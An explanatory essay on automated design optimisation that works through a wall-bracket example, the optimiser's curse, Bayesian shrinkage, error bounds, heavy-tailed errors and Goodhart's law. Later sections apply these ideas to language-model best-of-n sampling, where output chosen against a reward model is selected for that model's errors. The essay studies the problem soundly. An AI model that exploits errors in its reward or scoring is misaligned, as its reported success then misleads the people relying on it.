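# Why automated design depends on a correct simulator and objective

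## The parts of an automated design problem

In automated design, a computer program finds a design, whereas older software only drew or checked designs that people had proposed. An engineer describes a range of possible designs and a way of scoring them, and the program searches the range for the design with the best score. Engineers use the method for things such as aircraft wings, structural parts, microwave components and genetic circuits. It is also called design optimisation or simulation optimisation, or topology optimisation when the program decides where a part should have material and where it should have holes. A program can compare thousands or millions of candidates, but because it compares them by score, the design it returns is good only if the score is right for that particular design.

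### Four parts and a bracket

Nearly every automated design problem has four parts. The *search space* is the set of all designs that the program may return. The *simulator* predicts how a design would behave if built. The *objective*, together with any constraints, turns that predicted behaviour into a number. The *optimiser* searches for the design with the best number, for example by trying every candidate, following gradients or breeding new designs from good earlier ones. The first three parts make up the *specification*, which is all the information the optimiser has about the problem.

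Kamola's *Hybrid Approach to Design Optimisation* expresses this as minimising f(x, y), where x holds the decision variables, y holds the values the simulator computes from x, and both must stay within given limits. (Maximising f is the same as minimising −f.) One of its examples is a coal-fired plant that supplies a factory with steam. A skilled engineer chose 21 of the model's 539 variables as decision variables, and the performance index weighs earnings from electricity against the cost of coal.

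A wall bracket, for example, has to hold a load of 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100 kg mass, out from a wall. The search space is every aluminium structure that joins the load to two fixing points on the wall. The objective is stiffness per kilogram, which is the force needed to push the tip down by a millimetre, divided by the bracket's mass. A bracket that drops its load scores zero. The simulator calculates how far the metal stretches and shortens, but does not model buckling, the sudden sideways bowing of a slender part under compression, such as a drinking straw pressed on its end. The objective leaves out how hard the bracket is to make.

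Real design problems sometimes leave out buckling or manufacturability. In *Topology Optimization with linearized buckling criteria in 250 lines of Matlab*, Ferrari, Sigmund and Guest (2021) observed that almost all the teaching codes in their field dealt with stiffness. They found none that dealt with buckling, which takes a lot of computation. Their own code runs the buckling analysis only if the user puts the letter B in one of its arguments. *Exploring Feasible Design Spaces for Heterogeneous Constraints* (2019) describes topology optimisation as typically concerned more with performance than with whether the part can be made. The teaching framework in Mirzendehdel and Suresh's *STORX* (2026) keeps manufacturing constraints in a separate module. One of its worked examples, a beam with a hole, limits the area and bounds four dimensions but includes no other requirement about how to make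 the beam.

A few lines of algebra cover the simplest brackets in the space, those with two straight rods of length L running at 45 degrees from the load to the wall, one above and one below. A load F pulls on the upper rod and squeezes the lower one, each with a force of F/√2. If both rods have cross-section A, and the metal has elastic modulus E and density ρ, the stiffness at the tip is EA/L and the mass is 2ρAL. The score is then

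(EA/L) / (2ρAL) = E / (2ρL²)

and the cross-section has dropped out. Rods as thin as wire score exactly as well as rods as thick as a wrist. The force at which the lower rod buckles does depend on thickness, and for solid round rods it grows with the square of A. With half-metre aluminium rods, hinged at their ends, the score is about 52 kilonewtons per millimetre per kilogram at any thickness, but the lower rod has to be about 8.5 mm across to carry its share of the load. For 6 mm rods the simulator gives a tip deflection of a quarter of a millimetre and no sign of trouble. The real bracket would fold at about a quarter of its load.

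Ferrari and Sigmund (2018), in *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints*, gave an optimiser nearly this problem, on a grid of 90 by 210 cells with enough material to fill a fifth of it. When buckling was ignored, the optimiser produced two identical bars, the upper one in tension and the lower one in compression. They then required the structure to carry a set multiple of its load before it buckled. As they raised the multiple, the upper bar grew thinner and material moved to the lower part, which spread out into a small truss. The structure also became less stiff. Its compliance, a measure of how far it gives under load, was 0.5564 of the starting value with no buckling requirement and 0.6241, or 12% higher, when it had to carry its full load without buckling. Even a requirement set at half the load reduced stiffness somewhat, so the original two-bar design presumably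 buckles at less than half its intended load.

Making a part easier to manufacture can also reduce its performance. *Topology Optimization for Manufacturing with Accessible Support Structures* (2021) covers a 3D-printed General Electric bracket whose temporary supports have to be removed with a tool after printing. Requiring that the tool could reach all of them raised compliance (flexibility under load) by 10% in one build direction. An optimiser without that requirement in its objective would favour the stiffer design, even though the tool may not be able to reach all its supports.

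### Score, true value and error

Let U(x) be the score that the specification gives design x, and let V(x) be the design's true value on the same scale, meaning how good it would be for the people who wanted it. The error is e(x) = U(x) − V(x), and a design with positive error is overestimated.

The error has two sources. Let M(x) be the behaviour that the simulator predicts, W(x) the behaviour of the real thing, and J the objective. The score is U(x) = J(M(x)), and adding and subtracting J(W(x)) gives

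e(x) = [J(M(x)) − J(W(x))] + [J(W(x)) − V(x)].

The first bracket is the part due to the simulator, which a perfect simulator would remove. The second is the part due to the objective, which would remain even if the engineer tested every design on a rig instead of in the simulator, because it comes from specifying the wrong objective.

The table below illustrates the difference with three wall brackets. The scores follow from the algebra above, but the true values are invented examples of what might be assigned by an owner who wants a stiff, light bracket that the local workshop can make.

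| Two half-metre aluminium rods | U = J(M) | J(W) | V | Simulator part | Objective part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, 12 mm across | 52 | 52 | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| Solid, 6 mm across | 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Tubes, 30 mm across with a 0.3 mm wall | 52 | 52 | 20 | 0 | 32 |

The tubes contain as much metal as the 6 mm rods and will not buckle under this load, but they dent easily and few workshops would want to weld them.

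The two parts can have opposite signs and cancel, so a small total error at one design is weak evidence that either part is small. They can also be hard to tell apart. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) compared a simulator of genetic circuits that needs little compute with more detailed ones. It points out that each simulator scores a different physical property, so a gap between two of them mixes the effect of changing the objective with the effect of modeling the same objective more faithfully. Engineers can likewise describe a failure to account for buckling as missing physics or as a missing constraint. In practice, the repair requires adding both, because a buckling limit is useless until the simulator computes a buckling load.

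A simulator can include the relevant physics and still be inaccurate. For a plain compressed column, Ferrari and Sigmund found that a common type of simulation element overestimated the buckling load by almost 50% on a coarse mesh of 10 by 4 elements. On a mesh of 40 by 8, the error fell to 2.4%.

Finer meshes take longer, and slow simulators are the reason for a third part of the error. In *WingBench*, by Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), a test bed for programs that design aircraft wings, one full airflow simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours, against about a second for a learned model of the same quantities. Designers therefore often search on a *surrogate model*, a fast model fitted to data from the slow one. If S(x) is the behaviour that the surrogate predicts, the score becomes J(S(x)) and the error becomes

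e(x) = [J(S(x)) − J(M(x))] + [J(M(x)) − J(W(x))] + [J(W(x)) − V(x)].

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power modules (packaged electronic switches), gives figures for the first two terms, though for different quantities. The designs the search picked for the lowest stress in the ceramic looked about a quarter better on the surrogate than in the simulator. The simulator's predictions of the module's warpage differed from measurements by 15% to 34%. The surrogate term can be far larger than a quarter at the design the search returns, even when the surrogate did well on held-out test data. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on microwave components, calls this the "optimization illusion".

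V is the awkward term because the person it belongs to may be unable to write it down. If they could state it completely, the engineer would use it as the objective. Someone who orders a bracket will ask for it to be stiff and light, and may not realise that it also mustn't cover the wall socket until they see one that does. Teams that search for new materials sometimes find out late in a project that they have been optimising for the wrong criteria. The problem is worse when the objective is supposed to express human values in general.

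### What the optimiser has to go on

The claim under examination is a plain one. The optimiser receives U and nothing else, so it cannot tell a good design from a fault in the scoring. All three brackets in the table score 52, and no search procedure, however clever, could use that number to prefer the one that works. Suppose now that some small inaccuracy lifts the 6 mm rods to 53. An optimiser that does its job properly will return the 6 mm rods. (High scorers tend to be overestimates even when the scoring has no bias at all, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.)

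An engineer with the same simulator runs much less risk because she tests so few designs. She sketches three or four brackets of kinds that have held up shelves before and uses the simulator to choose among them. She would not draw a half-metre strut as thin as a pencil. Her choice of candidates makes up for what the simulator lacks, probably without her noticing. A program, by contrast, may return any design in the space, and these spaces are enormous. If each cell in Ferrari and Sigmund's grid either held metal or did not, there would be more than 10^5,000 possible layouts before any limit on material. Hardly any resemble a bracket that anyone has built. *The impact of AI on engineering design procedures for dynamical systems* (2024) lists "rather impractical designs" among the typical arguments against numerical optimisation.

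Some of the engineer's knowledge can go into the specification. In Kamola's power plant, the limits on the decision variables roughly match what a trained operator would consider reasonable and also mark where the model is valid. Schwabacher, Ellman and Hirsh (1998), in *Learning to Set Up Numerical Optimizations of Engineering Designs*, argue that the choice of starting design and the formulation of the search space affect whether an optimisation succeeds at all. Gelsey, Schwabacher and Smith (1996), in *Using Modeling Knowledge to Guide Design Space Search*, go further, arguing that an automated system must contain knowledge of its simulator's limits. They wrote functions that measure how badly a design violates each modelling assumption and gave these to the optimiser as constraints, which cut the computation needed to search for supersonic aircraft designs by a factor of ten or more.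 For the bracket, such a function could be as simple as a cap on a rod's length relative to its thickness, but someone has to think of including it.

Limiting each variable to a range still allows many unusual designs. The wings in *WingBench* have 38 variables, each confined to a range, and 93% of the designs in the underlying dataset lie within those ranges. Yang and colleagues note that the ranges still permit substantial extrapolation beyond the data. Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation in their studies, 4,009 produced no score, mostly because the software could not build a usable mesh around the wing. The programs kept proposing shapes that the simulator could not handle, although those wings were not necessarily physically impossible.

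### What "bottleneck" means

Let x_n be the design that the optimiser returns after comparing n candidates. The specification is the *bottleneck* when a larger n no longer raises V(x_n), even if U(x_n) keeps rising, and only a better search space, simulator or objective would produce better designs. A faster optimiser helps while the search is still too weak to find good designs that the specification would rank correctly. The specification can therefore become the bottleneck just because a project buys more computers.

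Flynn observed both states in a single experiment. The task was to choose the gates of a genetic circuit, the biological parts that make a cell compute a logical function, from sets small enough for him to score every combination and identify the best. Language models proposed designs, and he used the simpler simulator to select the winners. He then graded them against two more detailed references using regret, which is 0 for the best design available and 1 for the worst. One reference was the burden that the circuit puts on the cell's growth, which the simpler simulator does not represent. By this measure, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search grew stronger, so the extra search led to worse designs. The other reference was how clearly the circuit's on and off states differ. The design that ranked highest in the simpler simulator was also the best by this measure, and regret fell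 from 0.313 to 0.199 as the search grew stronger. This matched comparison covers one circuit type in one gate library. The references combine measurements of single gates, and no whole circuits were tested in the laboratory, so strictly these are gaps between models. Across all 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference that he scored in full, the simpler simulator's top-ranked design was the best in only six.

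Another way to look for a bottleneck is to keep the optimiser and change the evaluator. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) does this for devices that block or pass a band of frequencies, running the search once with a surrogate and once with an accurate solver scoring every candidate at every step. The surrogate was the bottleneck for the blocking devices, where using it alone gave significantly worse results than using the solver. It still found good designs for the passing devices, perhaps because such designs are more common in the design space and its training data included more of them.

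## Why the best-scoring design is usually overrated

An engineer can specify a problem carefully and still be disappointed by the design the search returns. Suppose her scores are unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero for any design she names in advance. She can take the score of such a design at face value, but the highest score in the search is too high on average, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Auction theorists already knew of a similar effect, the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value, even though each bidder's estimate is unbiased.

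The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a version that needs only two inequalities. Let x* be the design with the highest score and x° the design with the highest true value. Then

U(x*) − V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − V(x°) ≥ U(x°) − V(x°).

The first step holds because no design has a higher true value than x°, and the second because no design has a higher score than x*. We now average over the errors, holding the true values fixed. The errors don't affect which design is truly best, so the right-hand side is the error of a single fixed design, which averages zero. The left-hand side, the error of the top-scoring design, is never smaller than the right, so it averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the truly best design gets the top score every time.

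The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, independent, equal in size or even random in the everyday sense. Most simulators return the same number each time they run on the same design, so their errors never vary, but the engineer doesn't know where the errors are. If the errors lean neither way overall, her winners will still fall short of their scores on average over many projects. The blogger titotal makes this point about charity rankings in *The best cause will disappoint you*, where bad assumptions and arithmetic mistakes have the same effect as noisy trials.

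### How the overestimate grows with the search

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, but their scores contain random errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option and trusts its score will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

The largest error tends to grow as more designs are scored. If each score has probability F(v) of falling below v, and the scores are independent, then the probability that all n fall below v is F(v)ⁿ. A single normally distributed error has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard deviations above zero, but the chance that a hundred such errors all are is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. So if a hundred designs are all worthless, there is about a 90% chance that error alone lifts at least one score by more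 than two standard deviations.

| Equally good options, n | Expected overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | Upper bound √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The bound in the last column comes from a standard argument. If M is the largest of n standard normal errors, then for any positive t, exp(t·E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)]. That is at most the sum of E[exp(tX)] over the n errors X, which equals n·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

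When errors are normally distributed, the overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. Going from a hundred options to a million less than doubles it. The overestimate can grow much faster when the errors have heavier tails.

Equal true values are the worst case, because even perfect scores could not separate the options. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly, a distance Δ apart. Their published figures for this case were wrong, owing to an error in the simulation model that produced them, and Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction after a reader noticed. At Δ = 1, one standard deviation of the noise, the expected overestimate is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the search picks the truly best option 73% of the time. At Δ = 2 the figures are 0.21 and 92%, and at Δ = 3 they are 0.07 and 98%. The curse therefore fades as the options move apart, but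 a good deal more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. (Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old numbers.)

Errors that the options share also weaken the curse. Suppose two equally good options each score one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overestimated by half a unit on average. If the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero. For the wall bracket, a wrong value for the stiffness of aluminium would shift the score of every two-rod design by the same proportion and give none of them an advantage. Shared errors also make the formula misleading for a topology grid with 10^5,000 possible layouts, where it would give a bound of about 152 standard deviations. Two layouts that differ in one cell have nearly the same error, so the grid has far fewer independent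 errors than layouts.

The search may still have chosen well, even if it overrates its choice. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate of a decision's outcome rather than in the decision itself. In titotal's toy model, an evaluator ranks 30 charities. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the evaluator's estimates have errors of 50. Over ten thousand simulated rankings, the winner's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the top-ranked charity was still the best one slightly more than half the time, and funding it was still the right policy.

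A direct calculation agrees with the simulation. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112, so the best of 30 charities should score about 228 and truly save about 183. The best of a million would score about 544 and save about 435. Both the overestimate and the true value more than double. So when all the errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a stronger search keeps finding better designs, and the curse alone does not make the specification a bottleneck.

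### The least reliable scores win

The situation is different when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a program has to choose among ten designs whose scores are unbiased, with normally distributed errors. Five of the designs are worth $10 each, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100.

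The best score among the five good designs averages 10 + 1.16 × 2, or about $12.30. A bad design stays below that if its error is less than about $32, which is 0.32 of its standard deviation and has a probability of 0.627. All five bad designs stay below it with a probability of 0.627⁵, or just under 10%. A bad design therefore wins about 90% of the time, and the expected true value of the choice is

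0.097 × $10 + 0.903 × (−$20) ≈ −$17.

The average winning score is about $99. Picking one of the ten at random would lose only $5 on average, so the optimiser does worse here than random choice, even though each score is unbiased. The noisy designs win because a large positive error puts a design at the top of the ranking, and designs with large negative errors are not chosen.

This can happen even when the designs with noisier estimates are as good on average as the rest. In a second simulation, titotal gave half of the 30 charities errors of 200 instead of 50 and drew all the true effects from the same distribution. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a noisy charity 93% of the time, and in about 70% of cases this was a mistake. Ignoring the noisy half saved nearly twice as many lives.

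This is probably the most damaging form of the curse for automated design. Engineers check simulators against designs that people have built, so the scores are less reliable for unfamiliar designs. A search that ranks all designs together favours the unfamiliar ones for the same reason it favoured the $100 errors.

### Search without a list

Gradient ascent starts from one design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score fastest. Like most optimisers, it never lists the options and picks the one with the largest score. But the score is the true value plus the error, so its slope is the sum of their slopes, and the program can raise the score by increasing the error as well as the true value.

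Suppose a design has one variable, x, and its true value is V(x) = −kx²/2, so the best design is at x = 0 and is worth zero. Suppose also that the score has an error e(x) = ax, where a is as likely to be negative as positive, so the error averages zero at any fixed x. The program maximizes the score, ax − kx²/2, and stops at x = a/k. The score there is a²/(2k), but the true value is −a²/(2k). Whether a is positive or negative, the program chooses a design that scores higher than the true optimum but is worse. If a design has many variables, each with an error of this kind, the overestimates add up, so a single run on a wing with 38 variables would add 38 overestimates together.

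Evolutionary search also produces overrated designs, but the error builds up over repeated rounds. The program scores a population of designs, keeps the best few and makes altered copies of them. The scores of the designs it keeps are too high on average, because overrated designs are more likely to be kept. A simulator that overrates one design will usually overrate a near copy, so the copies inherit part of the error and the next round selects for more.

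An engineer can check the winning design by scoring it again with a second model fitted to fresh data. If errors were pure independent noise, the new score would be unbiased, but the check can fail when errors persist across similar designs or similar models. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show why in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Two models of the same type tend to be wrong in the same places, either because neither can represent the truth or because the fitting procedure smooths both in the same way. The second model then repeats the first model's mistakes and appears to confirm its score.

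Bastani and colleagues tested a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. They built a synthetic population in which no assignment could beat a random one, then applied the published method of fitting a model, optimising against it and using model predictions to estimate the benefit. This produced estimated gains of around 60%, while published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method would produce similar estimates even if the real gains didn't exist, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false. Bastani and colleagues also examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model and then optimised a decision. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the benefit, including 35 that used the same model they had optimised against.

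### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about the true value and combine it with what one believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that the true values of designs of some kind have mean m and standard deviation τ, and that scores have unbiased errors with standard deviation σ. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of a design's true value is

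V̂(x) = αU(x) + (1 − α)m, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every score towards the mean, and pulls noisier scores more strongly. In titotal's model, m is 0, τ is 100 and σ is 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For the charities with errors of 200, α is 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50.

The correction works because V̂(x) is the average true value of design x given all the scores. The choice depends only on those scores, so it adds no further information, and the estimate for the winner is still right on average. When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps the ranking the same and only lowers the winner's estimated value. When some scores are noisier than others, it can also change which design wins. With the correction, titotal's evaluator chose a low-noise charity 90% of the time and was right in 75% of cases.

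Shrinking the scores also fixes the ten-design example. If the engineer expects designs to be worth about zero, give or take $20, the weight on a score is 0.99 for the reliable designs and 0.04 for the noisy ones. A noisy score of $99 then shrinks to less than $4, while a reliable score of $12.30 stays above $12. The engineer now picks a bad design less than once in a hundred choices.

That assumes she knows which five scores are noisy. If she mistakes one of the bad designs for a reliable one and gives it a standard deviation of $2, its score escapes the correction and it wins about 37% of the time. The search is then in effect selecting for errors in her noise estimates instead of errors in the scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended this point to objectives meant to express human values. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends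 the Bayesian remedy, had a similar worry that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates, which may have the same problem. This overstates the problem, since the new estimates are better whenever the prior and the noise levels are roughly right, but the search will still find the designs for which they are wrong.

The probability distributions that Bayes' rule needs are also hard to get roughly right. "Where do you get these pdf's?" asks Ben-Haim. An evaluator sees only the scores, whose spread mixes real differences with errors. A standard deviation of 112 fits titotal's values of τ = 100 for the real differences and σ = 50 for the errors, but it fits τ = 50 and σ = 100 equally well. A score of 250 implies a true value of 200 in the first case and 50 in the second. Only independent evidence about the errors, such as tests of built designs, can settle which is right. According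 to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of such difficulties, although it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on one experiment.

Technology companies are better placed because they run thousands of randomised trials of product changes and can estimate the noise in each one. They can then learn the prior from past trials, an approach known as *empirical Bayes*. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2022) studies how well this works for picking the best of many options with unequal noise. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) compares corrected and uncorrected estimates on 167 experiments that Meta ran twice. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and the paper's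 own variant reduced it by 21%. The uncorrected 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so selection had probably not distorted these experiments much.

Their variant is meant to be safer when the prior is wrong. It assumes a wider spread of true values for larger scores, so it shrinks moderate scores and leaves extreme ones almost unchanged. With titotal's numbers, a score of 1,000 becomes 800 under ordinary shrinkage and about 990 under the variant. In a fuller paper of the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) present this as a way to preserve the strongest signals. That makes sense for product trials, where the noise is well measured and a huge effect is likely to be real. In automated design, it seems better to shrink extreme scores more than moderate ones, because an extreme score may well come from a fault that nobody has measured.

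Mudd and colleagues also explain when a Bayesian needs no further adjustment for selection. If a company tests many different changes and launches the winners, a sound prior is enough. The same is true for an engineer who scores a thousand designs once each. But if the company tests one change many times and keeps only the trials that came out well, it also has to model how it selected them. So does an engineer who reruns a single design under different mesh settings and reports the best run.

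Shrinkage can do little about physics missing from the simulator, as with the 6 mm bracket rods that looked excellent but would have buckled. Suppose the engineer has tested several thick-rodded brackets and found the simulator's scores off by about 2, and she expects brackets in general to score 30, give or take 15. She then gives a new score a weight of 15²/(15² + 2²) = 225/229, or 0.98. If the thin rods score 53, shrinkage lowers their score only to 52.6, even though their true value is zero.

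## How accurate the score has to be

No simulator is exact, so an engineer needs to know how much error a search can stand. The simplest guarantee assumes that the score is never off by more than some amount ε, in either direction, for any design in the search space. If x* is the design with the highest score and x° the design with the highest true value, then

V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − ε ≥ U(x°) − ε ≥ V(x°) − 2ε.

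The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no design scores higher than x*. The returned design is therefore worth at most 2ε less than the best one, however many designs the program compares. The factor of two is needed. With ε = 1, a design worth 10 may score 9 while a design worth 8.01 scores 9.01, so the search returns a design worth 1.99 less than the best one. The optimiser's curse still applies, but it can't inflate the returned design's score by more than ε.

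### Overestimates and underestimates

This guarantee asks for more accuracy than the search needs. Suppose the score overestimates no design by more than a, and let x′ be any good design that the score underestimates by at most b. The same three steps give

V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − a ≥ U(x′) − a ≥ V(x′) − a − b.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved this bound for whichever x′ makes it strongest, and showed that it is tight. Setting x′ = x° and a = b = ε gives the 2ε result. The limit on overestimates has to hold for every design in the space, but the limit on underestimates only has to hold for one excellent design, so the score can rate any number of other good designs as worthless without making the result worse.

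For the wall bracket, an engineer worried about buckling could give a score of zero to every bracket with rods less than 12 mm across. Solid rods only need to be about 8.5 mm across, so this rule underestimates many sound brackets by about 50 points, and a two-sided ε would have to be about 50. Yet the rule costs almost nothing, because the 12 mm rods keep their score and the rods that would fold lose theirs. (The thin-walled tubes would need a rule of their own.)

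An error that all designs share is harmless too. If the simulator adds 10 points to every score, a is 10 and b is −10, so they cancel.

Buckman and colleagues studied programs that choose a *policy*, a rule for how to act in each situation, from a fixed set of past records. Records of an expert are enough to make b small for one good policy. But a is small only if the records are informative about every policy the program might choose, including the bad ones. The researchers argue that most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies, few good ones and little data on most of them. A program that takes its estimates at face value will then probably overestimate several bad policies and pick one.

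### A small average error

Engineers often report a simulator's accuracy as an average over test designs, but that average is of very little use for judging the largest overestimate. Suppose a simulator scores a million designs, and 999,999 of the scores are exactly correct and spread evenly between 0 and 100. The remaining design has a true value of −50 but a score of 1,000. The mean error is 1,050 divided by a million, or about 0.001, and the correlation between score and true value is above 0.999. A program that picks the highest-scoring of the million designs will still return the incorrectly scored one every time.

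A weaker search will probably miss the faulty design. If the program draws n designs at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that the draw includes the faulty design is n in a million.

| Designs compared, n | Chance of returning the faulty design | Average true value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 90.9 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 98.5 |
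| 100,000 | 10% | 85.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | −50 |

The average true value peaks at a little over 800 designs. Beyond that, each extra design adds more risk than benefit.

In a small search, the average error still gives a useful limit on the winner's overestimate. If the overestimates average m across the whole space, counting designs that aren't overestimated as zero, then the overestimates among n randomly drawn designs add up to nm on average. The winner's overestimate cannot exceed their sum. Here m is 0.00105, so the winner's expected overestimate is at most about 1 in a search of a thousand designs and 1,050 in a search of a million. This limit assumes random draws, and a program that follows the slope of the score may reach the fault much sooner.

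Language-model developers use this kind of random search under the name *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers, and a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on the reward model only through a curve Q(u), the average true value of answers whose score is higher than a fraction u of all scores. The highest of n random fractions has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true value of the chosen answer is

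∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

With n = 1,000, the highest-scoring answer comes from the top 0.5% of the score distribution more than 99% of the time, so how well the reward model ranks answers below that range hardly matters. Researchers therefore measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test separately from the performance of a system optimised against that model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) traces this distinction to several earlier evaluations.

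### Light and heavy tails

In many problems, nobody can put a useful limit on how much the score might overestimate a design. Whether more search helps then depends on how common large errors are compared with large true values.

If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the charity rankings, a higher score always predicts a higher value, and more search keeps helping. But the improvement is slow even with a perfect score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that in a Gaussian model, the average gain from choosing among N samples is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, however they are chosen.

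Rare but very large errors change the result. Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution and that 999 in 1,000 designs have no error. Each of the other designs has an error that is independent of its true value and exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. A direct calculation gives the average true value of the designs that score above a threshold.

| Score above | Average true value |
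|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 |

About one design in 740 has a true value above 3, which is more common than an error that large. About one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5, while one in 25,000 has an error above 5. So almost every score above 5 belongs to an ordinary design with a large error, and selecting for even higher scores only selects for larger errors.

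*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the gain from selecting high-scoring designs can vanish completely. The theorem requires the value V and the error X to be independent and V to have a finite mean. The error must also be *subexponential*, as power laws and lognormal distributions are, which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The error's tail must also be sufficiently heavier than the value's, in the sense that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1. Under these conditions, the average true value of designs that score above t falls back to the average of all designs as t grows.

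They also proved a converse for light-tailed errors, such as normal ones. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and the true value V is independent of the error X and has no upper limit, then the average true value of designs above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier blog post on this work, explains the difference. Under a normal distribution, extremes are so rare that a very high total most likely comes from a moderately high value plus a moderately high error. With heavy tails, nearly all of a very high total most likely comes from just one of the two, usually the one with the heavier tail.

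The post also points out that optimisation never does worse than a random choice when the error X is independent of a design's value. A design of value v scores at least t with probability P(X ≥ t − v). This probability rises with v, so selecting for high scores can only favour better designs.

Without independence, selection can do harm. In the ten-design example above, the bad designs had the noisiest scores, and picking the top scorer lost more money than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues give a milder case with normal errors. Values follow a standard normal distribution, designs with values between −1 and 1 have unbiased errors with variance 4, and all other designs have exact scores. A score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a design in the noisy range than from one worth more than 6. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected designs goes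 to 1, not to zero as the paper states, because designs at the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to qualify. Extreme selection therefore yields mediocre designs even though better ones exist and have exact scores.

Normal distributions can also produce a rise followed by a fall. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a few extra samples help and many extra samples hurt. The highest of n scores in each group is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), and setting the two groups equal gives a rough turning point of

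n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is about 3,000 samples when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but about 7 when it is 1.5. A developer who misjudged that standard deviation by a quarter of a point could easily take too many samples.

Among the top-scoring designs, a higher score can predict a worse design. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that scores near the top correlate negatively with true value when the score's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value has.

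### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The optimiser's curse and the independent heavy-tailed errors above are both examples. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this kind of Goodhart is the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it.

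In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches designs unlike any whose score someone has checked. The relationship between score and value may be an approximation that fails for these designs, or the real behaviour may change past some point, as when a rod becomes thin enough to buckle.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from changing something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose heavy brackets last longer only because careful workshops build them heavy. A program that adds weight will then raise a score based on weight without making any bracket last longer. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals, such as a supplier who learns which test a buyer runs and makes parts to pass it.

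### Curves for reward models

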